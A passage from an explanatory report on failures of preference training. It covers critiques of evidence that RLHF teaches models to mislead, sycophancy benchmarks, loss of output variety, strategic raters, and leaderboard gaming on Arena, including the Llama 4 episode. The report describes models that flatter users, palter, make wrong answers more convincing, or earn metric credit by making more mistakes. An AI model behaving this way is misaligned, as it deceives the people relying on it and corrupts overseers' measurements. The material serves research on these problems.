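Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with this apparently strong evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to deceive. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they inspected the code for the reading task. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the program kept only the first few hundred. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could reward an argument only for sounding good. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

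They then gave the full story to both the generator and the general reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and let the generator reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during tuning. When they kept the newer model but withheld the story again, accuracy stayed near chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the models the story.

Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was part of the design, because real raters often can't check long documents either. That situation is reasonable to study, but the original paper did not describe it. In most real applications, the generator also has access to the document it is discussing. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, where the program had cut off about a third of the prompts, or repeat the test with people. Their results cannot rule out that a tuned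 model that is right 72% of the time makes its remaining errors more convincing.

Tuning can make wrong answers more persuasive if the reward depends on how convincing an answer looks and the generator can't easily increase its reward by answering correctly. If answering correctly is an easier way to earn the reward, tuning may improve accuracy instead.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related effect without relying on wrong answers. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers earned the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In a test based on a marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). This doesn't prove that more people were misled, but it shows that answers can become less candid as satisfaction rises.

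### Sycophancy in recent models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who analysed the preference datasets, also tested 14 models in a study published in October 2026. The test, SycoDrift, contains 3,298 messages written to tempt a chatbot into agreeing with a doubtful claim. Agreement counts as a failure only if the claim called for correction or qualification. The AI grader matched human judgments about 92% of the time. The newest models tested were Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all older than the leading models of December 2026.

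Failure rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Some Claude models had rates close to zero, so heavy sycophancy is not inevitable in a commercial chatbot. The test doesn't show which part of their training kept the rates low.

Sycophancy depends a lot on what the model knows about the user. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the failure rate in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, and a long conversation about mathematics and science slightly reduced sycophancy. Models also gave in more often to users who seemed closed to disagreement, failing 34.2% of the time on average, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to it.

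The researchers invented the users and wrote the messages to provoke sycophancy, so these rates don't estimate everyday behaviour. They also can't be compared directly with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found on Reddit posts, because that study used different models and measured approval of people's actions.

### Would better ratings be enough?

One could argue that the fault lies in how developers collect ratings, and that better instructions, expert raters or delayed feedback would fix it. Each would probably help with some of these failures.

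**Better instructions** can tell raters to reward honest disagreement. The small preference for agreement in Community Alignment suggests that how ratings are collected matters, though no experiment has isolated the effect of the instructions. The evidence for AI judges is more direct. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the text that Claude 2's reward model read, it chose truthful answers more often, but the improvement was much smaller than a perfect judge would have achieved.

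Well-meant instructions can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 values likely to cause trouble and used the rubrics to train a small Llama model. Training with rubrics that emphasised these values produced inappropriate agreement 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for rubrics that emphasised their opposites. The gap was still growing when training stopped. The effect was modest, and 20 randomly chosen values had no consistent effect, but a developer could easily write "be supportive" into a rubric without expecting it to affect accuracy.

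**Expert raters** are the best remedy for false beliefs and for answers that ordinary raters can't check. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of answers to 266 misconceptions. One answer persuasively agreed with the user, and the other explained the mistake. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. They had no internet access, so a specialist who could look things up should do much better. Wen and colleagues found that models tuned with a reward for correctness itself became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

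Expertise helps less with personal advice. A therapist who rates a conversation about a quarrel hears only the user's side, and may not know whether an apology would help. But unlike the user, the therapist has no personal stake in being told that the user was right. OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, so the difficulty there was persuading the company to give a few experts' doubts more weight than many users' approval.

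With **delayed feedback**, people rate an answer after they have seen its consequences. This method targets their longer-term interest most directly. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said it would revise its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not explain how it would measure this or give any results in either of its statements.

Long-term outcomes are much noisier than immediate reactions. Suppose frank advice raises the share of people who have made up with a friend a month later from 50% to 55%. A developer would need about 800 follow-up answers for each version of the chatbot before the difference exceeded two standard errors. Detecting a rise in immediate approval from 50% to 70% would take fewer than 50 answers per version. People who had quarrelled again might also be less likely to reply. Those who did reply might have had dozens of other conversations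 with the chatbot in the meantime, any of which could have influenced the outcome.

Asking users to rate advice later also doesn't guarantee more accurate ratings. If a chatbot convinces someone that a friend was to blame for an argument, that person may still be satisfied with the advice a month later, even after losing the friend. Flattery would have less influence on answers about what happened, such as whether the two are speaking again, than on satisfaction ratings. But the developer would then have to decide which outcomes are good for the user, and ending a friendship is sometimes the right choice.

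## Loss of variety in outputs

The seventh assumption is that people can judge outputs one at a time. A rater who scores an answer, or chooses between two, does not see what else the generator would have written. The assumption fails when the value of one output depends on the others. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produced the same one, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. Each answer might deserve a good rating, but four of the five are useless to someone who wanted more than one joke.

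Variety can decline in three ways:

- Repetition: one model gives much the same answer each time it receives a prompt. This affects users who ask for another suggestion.
- House style: one model writes in the same way on different prompts, for example by opening a recipe, a eulogy and a cover letter with the same cheerful phrase. Readers notice it only after seeing many outputs.
- Convergence: different models give similar answers to the same prompt, so asking a second chatbot adds little.

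Any of these can occur without the others. Two chatbots might each tell only one joke about coffee, but not the same one. A model that writes in a very consistent style may still produce many different ideas.

### Small preferences and small β

Suppose the starting model produces two jokes equally often, and 55% of raters prefer the first. In the exact solution of the standard objective, the tuned model produces the second joke 45% of the time at β = 1 and 12% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, the second joke appears about once in 23,000 answers. The 45% who preferred it lose most, but the majority also gets less variety.

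*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards less varied outputs to the goal of maximising average reward. The KL penalty counters this pressure but doesn't remove it.

### Raters' taste for the familiar

Variety can also shrink when raters see no difference in merit. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes that people favour familiar, predictable text, partly because it is easier to process. The paper calls this typicality bias, and represents it by adding α times the log of the starting probability to the reward:

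r(x, y) = merit + α log π₀(y | x)

Putting this reward into the exact solution gives

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(merit / β) / Z(x)

If α = β and raters consider three answers equally good, tuning squares the answers' starting probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the rarest answer loses almost four-fifths of its probability.

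The researchers tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which untuned model measured typicality. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so part of this effect may be a preference for better writing.

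These estimates also can't go straight into the formula, because they are based on log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, 0.57 per token corresponds to an α of 0.0057, so at β = 0.1 the exponent would be 1.06 instead of 6.7. The bias could still matter, because an answer whose average log-probability per token is 0.2 higher would gain 0.11 points of reward, enough to triple its odds at that β.

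### Which stage of training reduces variety

The best-known early experiment is in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), by Robert Kirk (not the Kirk of the PRISM study), Mediratta and colleagues. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, first by imitation and then with PPO, and generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After PPO, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, but contradicted one another about as often as before.

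Outputs for different posts also became slightly less varied, which suggests a house style. Best-of-16 with the same reward model caused no loss on those measures, so the reward model alone can't explain it. Raising β reduced variety further, even though it should have moved the model back towards its more varied starting point. The trained model was therefore probably some way from the exact solution.

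This study's evidence that variety falls comes mainly from summarization, and its evidence that models handle unfamiliar prompts better comes mainly from instruction following, though researchers often cite it for a trade-off between the two. GPT-4 judged that models trained with PPO handled unfamiliar multi-step instructions much better than those trained by imitation, but Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety among these models. They suspect that their measures don't work well on long answers. On summaries, where variety fell, quality dropped by a similar amount for both methods when the source changed from Reddit posts to news articles.

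Later work suggests that much of the repetition exists before preference training. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) followed two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through imitation, DPO and training on verifiable rewards. They turned each answer into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and measured the similarity between embeddings, where 1 means they point in the same direction. After imitation alone, a model's 50 answers to an open-ended prompt usually had an average similarity above 0.7. The later stages raised it only modestly.

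They also tested models that had learned only to predict text. Llama 3.1 8B's metaphors varied when it completed a plain sentence about time, but 87% of them compared time to a river when the preceding text began "Sure! Happy to help." In another experiment, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on about 1,000 examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. The model kept writing about rivers, and it adopted an unlikely comparison of this kind only after training on five to seven copies of it.

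So preference training seems to strengthen a model's existing tendency towards certain outputs, as the typicality formula predicts. But the detailed tests covered metaphors on only five topics, and recent models may have learned chatbot habits from text in their original training data.

### Similarity between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how similar answers to the same prompt are, both within one model and between models. It used 100 open-ended prompts from real users and drew 50 answers per prompt from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models to the same prompt had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts. For a self-help page, two Qwen models wrote the identical motto "Empower Your Journey: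 Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

Answers to unrelated prompts are a weak comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a subject. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of pairs in the original study. The excess is real, but much smaller than the figures for unrelated prompts imply.

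The critique doesn't show that models give varied answers. Of the time metaphors from 43 of the original models, 90% used a river, as did 81% of those from 15 more recent models. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody can tell whether 81% is unusually high without human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

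*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers from 23 models with human answers in several languages. Answers from different model families were more alike than answers from different people. The exceptions all involved two very small models that often wrote gibberish outside English. If some people secretly used AI to write their answers, the real gap between models and people is probably larger.

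Embeddings also miss much of what makes texts differ. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 279 prompts using 25 measures. The table shows three of these measures as distances, where 0 means identical.

| Measure | Same model, same prompt | Different models, same prompt | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
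| Shared wording | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Type of opening | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Different models' answers were close in overall meaning but opened quite differently. Two models' openings were hardly more alike when the models answered the same prompt than when they answered different ones, so openings seem to depend more on the model than on the prompt, as one would expect if each model has its own style.

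Between 2024 and 2026, individual models became more repetitive, but the evidence on whether different models became more alike was mixed. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models and found that a model's answers to the same prompt grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Answers from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. The embeddings of those answers moved 10% closer, but their content, compared sentence by sentence, moved 10% further apart. The models were mostly small, and their sizes changed between releases, so these trends may not hold for the leading closed models.

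Preference training seems to make different models' answers more similar in meaning. The distance in meaning between OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 answers fell from 0.25 after imitation training to 0.17 after DPO, though their openings and use of headings became less alike. The Allen Institute for AI developed both families, so models from competing companies might not converge as much.

Convergence matters most to people who consult several models hoping for independent ideas. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) asked 12 models for research hypotheses, and hypotheses from different models were almost as similar to each other as those from repeated attempts by a single model.

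### When less variety is better

For factual questions, less variety is usually an improvement. If tuning raises the share of correct answers from 70% to 99%, the answers vary less because fewer are wrong.

Many requests have no single right answer, though. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort short English queries from real chatbot users. Of the queries it classed as either open-ended or closed-ended, about three-quarters were open-ended. That share overstates the demand for variety, because someone who asks once for an explanation of inflation needs only one good answer. But if a million students ask for an essay topic and get the same suggestion, each may be happy with it, while their teachers have to read many essays on the same topic.

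Variety is also worth little if most of the outputs are unusable. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to write programs of any kind that could process a given input. They counted only programs that ran without errors, and treated them as different only if their results differed. By this measure, preference-tuned models offered more variety than untuned or imitation-trained ones, although their working programs, taken alone, were less varied. For example, if 20 of an untuned model's 100 programs run and all 20 behave differently, the user has 20 options, whereas if 80 of a tuned model's 100 programs run but share 40 behaviours, the user has 40. The researchers found a similar advantage in creative writing, but there an AI model judged both quality and similarity.

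### Asking for several answers

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* compares asking for five answers with a probability for each, asking for one answer at a time, and asking for a plain list of five. The table shows an automatic variety score out of 100, with people's ratings of variety on a scale of 1 to 4 in brackets.

| Task | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
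|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 (1.90) | 18.3 (2.07) | 21.9 (2.39) |
| Stories | 22.2 (2.74) | 29.6 (2.76) | 34.7 (3.06) |
| Jokes | 30.0 (1.83) | 58.8 (2.93) | 62.5 (3.01) |

Asking for a plain list provided nearly all of the benefit for jokes, but for stories, people noticed almost no improvement until the prompt also included a request for probabilities. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that the method recovered about two-thirds of the untuned model's variety, so tuning had made many answers rare without eliminating them. Quality fell somewhat, mainly in smaller models.

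Asking for probabilities may not help with other tasks. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested models on simple questions with many valid answers and found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked only for the answers and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities.

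Rewording a request for a single answer increases variety less than embedding-based measures indicate. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several rewordings, including one that asked models for metaphors in the voice of a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers that an AI model could classify, the strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The rewordings also increased differences between models less than they increased variety within each model's answers, so they are a weaker remedy for convergence between models.

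### Rewarding variety

Developers can train for variety, for example by subtracting a penalty from an answer's score based on how similar it is to the generator's other answers to the same prompt. Suppose joke A scores 1.0, joke B scores 0.9, and the penalty is half the joke's average similarity to the other answers. If the generator nearly always produces A, then A's average similarity is about 1 and its score falls to about 0.5. If B's average similarity is 0.3, its score falls only to 0.75, so training makes B more common.

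The generator can also earn this bonus by rewording one idea, if the similarity measure responds to wording. A poor measure of variety can be over-optimised in this way, just as a poor measure of quality can. When Qiu and colleagues asked people how close pairs of answers were in meaning, embedding similarity correlated with their judgments at 0.42, compared with 0.61 for the sentence-by-sentence measure.

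*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each output's reward by its probability, which avoids the need to measure similarity. If training holds that probability fixed during each update, the generator learns to produce outputs in proportion to their rewards. With two possible outputs, rewards of 1 and 0.9 would lead it to produce them 53% and 47% of the time. This suits rewards for which zero has a fixed meaning, such as the share of tests that a program passes. Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero, so adding 10 to both scores would leave their meaning unchanged but make the split nearly 50–50.

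### Rating sets of outputs

Raters could also judge several outputs together. Suppose 60% of users like only joke A, 40% like only joke B, and each user asks for two jokes. If raters compare single jokes, A wins 60% of the time. Tuning at β = 0.1 then turns a generator that told both jokes equally often into one that tells A 98% of the time, and two separate draws give only 61% of users a joke they like. Separate draws could raise that to at most 76%, by telling A 60% of the time, while giving each user one of each joke would satisfy everyone.

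Comparisons between sets of jokes can reveal this. If people choose between a set with two copies of A and a set with one copy of each joke, the 40% who like B choose the mixed set. The others have no reason to prefer either set, so if they choose at random, the mixed set wins 70% of the time. By the same reasoning, it beats two copies of B 80% of the time. The generator could then learn to write both jokes in one answer, using the same training algorithms as before.

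A set of five stories takes about five times as long to read as one, which makes fatigue and skimming more likely, and a single rating of the whole set doesn't show which story was weak. None of the experiments above trained a generator on people's ratings of sets, so the case for doing so is still mostly theoretical.

A developer could also use set ratings to choose β, which would take only enough ratings to compare a few versions of the model, each trained with a different β. Comparing single stories tends to favor a version that always writes its best one. If raters saw three stories from each version, they could also mark down repetition.

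## Strategic ratings and public vote leaderboards

The eighth assumption is that raters answer sincerely and do not use their ratings to steer the result. A strategic rater knows which answer is better but reports something else to bring the tuned generator closer to what that rater wants. A biased rater, by contrast, gives an honest but mistaken opinion. A vandal who clicks at random has no preferred outcome and mostly adds noise.

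### Exaggeration, averages and medians

Suppose five raters each say how cautious a chatbot's medical answers should be, from 0 to 10 (most cautious). Four answer 4, 4, 5 and 5. The fifth wants a 6. The table shows what happens if the developer uses the average or the median (the middle value).

| Fifth rater's answer | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (honest) | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 5 |
| 0 | 3.6 | 4 |

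Under averaging, the fifth rater can bring the result much closer to 6 by claiming to want 10. If everyone did this, the answers would show which direction people wanted to move the result but not how far. Exaggerating doesn't move the median, because the median depends only on which side of it each answer falls. The fifth rater could move it only by giving an answer below 5, which would take the result further from 6.

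The median works here because the raters have single-peaked preferences, meaning each has one ideal point on a scale and likes results less the further they are from it. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* covers a theorem by Hervé Moulin that describes which voting rules make honesty each rater's best strategy when preferences are single-peaked.

Raters can also exaggerate when they compare answers. In the earlier example, where 55% of raters ranked three answers A, B, C and 45% ranked them B, C, A, the Bradley–Terry scores put B first. If everyone in the larger group falsely chose C over B, B's average win rate would fall from 72.5% to 45%, and A would come first with 55%. About two-thirds of the larger group would have to lie for A to come first. Strategic rating is more plausible from an organised group with a stake in the result than from one paid rater among hundreds, who has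 little influence and usually doesn't know what the others chose.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers voting rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If voters can hold any ranking and at least three options can win, every such rule either always follows one particular voter's ranking or sometimes rewards a voter for lying about theirs.

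So a developer who pools raters' preferences can't expect to find a rule that is immune to strategic rating in every situation. But the theorem doesn't show that raters do lie, that they would know how to, or that lying would often help them. It also doesn't apply when only two options can win, since under majority rule nobody gains by voting for the option they like less. Raters who compare just two outputs can still have an incentive to lie, because each comparison also affects how the reward model scores many other outputs.

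### The price of removing the incentive

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out what the theorem means for preference training. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. In their model, each rater's benefit from an output is a weighted sum of its features, and the developer wants the highest average benefit.

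In one of their examples, one rater cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Answer A has 0.5 units of each, and answer B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total benefit of 1 against 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater's benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

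Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. With one of them, a single strategic rater can in the worst case reduce the average benefit to almost nothing.

Completely removing the incentive to lie can also greatly reduce the average benefit to raters. The researchers proved that with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit. For example, suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite answer that gives them a benefit of 1 and everyone else nothing, while a compromise answer would give everyone 0.99. Always choosing one particular rater's favourite gives nobody a reason to lie, but the average benefit is only 0.01. This is a worst case, and the loss would be much smaller if the raters wanted similar things.

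The researchers' own method leaves raters a small incentive to lie in exchange for better results. It fits a separate set of weights to each rater's comparisons and takes the median weight for each feature. Because these weights are only estimates, it chooses the generator that does best under the most pessimistic weights consistent with the data. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater would halve the limit on what a rater can gain by lying.

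The guarantee needs a lot of data. The shortfall in average benefit is at most roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. Doubling the number of raters shrinks the first term, but to stop the second from growing, each rater must supply four times as many comparisons, or eight times as many in total. The method also assumes that the generator can adjust each feature independently, so that any level of detail can go with any level of warmth.

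A median also ignores how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example, the median weight on mentioning the grant would be slightly negative, so the chatbot would leave it out. The median therefore limits the effect of exaggerated ratings, but it also limits the effect of a minority's strong preference when that preference is sincere.

Other researchers have proposed payments that make honesty the rater's best choice, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider these often impractical. Their results don't measure how often real raters misreport.

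Deliberate tampering is a related threat, because even a small amount of hostile feedback can alter a model. Defences include training methods that tolerate some corrupted ratings and filters that remove raters with unusual voting patterns.

### How Arena turns votes into ranks

Developers often have the most to gain from public leaderboards. The best-known public leaderboard is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a Bradley–Terry model then converts the votes into scores. It gives each chatbot one score for all its answers, whereas a reward model scores each answer. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of votes, excluding ties.

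This method accounts for the strength of each model's opponents and can compare models that have never met, as long as other models link them. Arena includes extra terms in the formula to estimate how much style affects votes, so that it can remove that effect from the score. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has given less weight to each vote in common matchups since July 2025, so that popular models don't dominate the calculation.

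Arena ranks models by score and also reports the best and worst ranks for each model that are consistent with the statistical uncertainty. A model in third place might have a range of second to sixth, in which case its lead over the fourth-place model may be due to chance.

Arena also discards votes from conversations in which the visitor asks a model for its name, because those votes might reflect loyalty to a company. They account for less than 4% of votes. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous. That filter targets arbitrary voting, and it may miss a fan who votes for one company's models only some of the time.

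### Private testing and unequal data

Even if every voter is sincere, developers can be strategic about which models they enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed data on 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that some developers tested many versions privately and published only the best score. By their count, Meta tested 27 private versions and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

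Publishing the best of several noisy scores exaggerates a model's quality, just as best-of-N favours outputs that the reward model overrates. To test this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them.

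According to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the identical copies' scores differed by no more than normal statistical error. That is correct, but choosing the highest of several scores tends to select one that this error has inflated. If each score has a margin of error of 21 points, as in this test, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 21 points too high on average. That score would imply winning 53% of votes against an equally good model.

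LMArena estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and pointed out that it disappears as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues' simulations produced larger effects. Their paper is inconsistent about the size, however, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena also objected that these figures depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary.

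Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an unfair gain. New votes remove a lead that came from luck, but not one that came from choosing the version voters really like most. LMArena considers the second kind of lead legitimate, because it thinks a leaderboard should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that a model can suit Arena's voters without being better elsewhere.

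They also found that developers had very unequal access to Arena's data. Models from OpenAI and Google received an estimated 20.4% and 19.2% of it, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. LMArena replied that open models had received 40.9%, not 8.8%. Most of this dispute is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding the open-weight models brings their total to 38.6%.

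Access to the data matters because it shows developers what voters ask. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word the following month. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data and compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the website. The model won 23.5% of the time with no Arena data in the mixture, 42.7% with 30% Arena data, and 49.9% with 70%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

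LMArena objected that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that the model would have gained as much under human voting. The researchers responded partly by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena's rankings. But a test that ranks ordinary models correctly can still overrate a model trained on prompts very similar to its own.

The two sides also disagreed about whether testing was open to all. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena said its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed.

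### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released a family of models called Llama 4. An "experimental" version of one of them, Maverick, ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different version to the public. A news report in the AI Incident Database says Meta had disclosed in fine print that the leaderboard version was "optimized for conversationality".

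LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". However, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. Nothing in these accounts suggests the voters were insincere. They chose the answers they liked, but the ranking didn't apply to the model people could download.

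### Rules and rankings in late 2026

The rules now address that problem. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of late October 2026, requires a developer that wants a score listed before a model's general release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. The policy also requires at least 30 days of access to a listed model.

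Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model that went through anonymous testing as "preliminary" until the model receives enough new votes after its release. This should remove most of the benefit of a lucky score. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had recommended this after finding that 205 models had dropped out of use, while the official list had only 47.

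But Arena hasn't adopted two of their main proposals, which were to publish every score and to strictly limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Developers can still test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw any versions they don't want. They also still receive conversation data from these tests.

Arena has also changed how it collects and analyses votes. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of chats with a single model into contests between two models. These votes favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies in the chat. Arena began counting the votes in May, after adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model to correct for both biases.

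Some of Arena's newer rankings rely less on votes. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks AI agents partly by what happens during real tasks, such as whether users download the files an agent produces or have to retry. In July, Arena introduced a leaderboard that combines preference with factual accuracy. These measures can also reward the wrong thing. Until September, Agent Arena's "steerability" score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit.

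In October 2026, Arena also announced that it had trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on 5 million of its votes and rubrics, and that the model had reached second place on its text-to-image leaderboard. This is more direct evidence than the ArenaHard experiment that Arena's data can raise a model's rank, although the rubrics may have contributed. Visitors to Arena's website supplied both the training votes and the ranking, so second place doesn't show how much people elsewhere would like the images.
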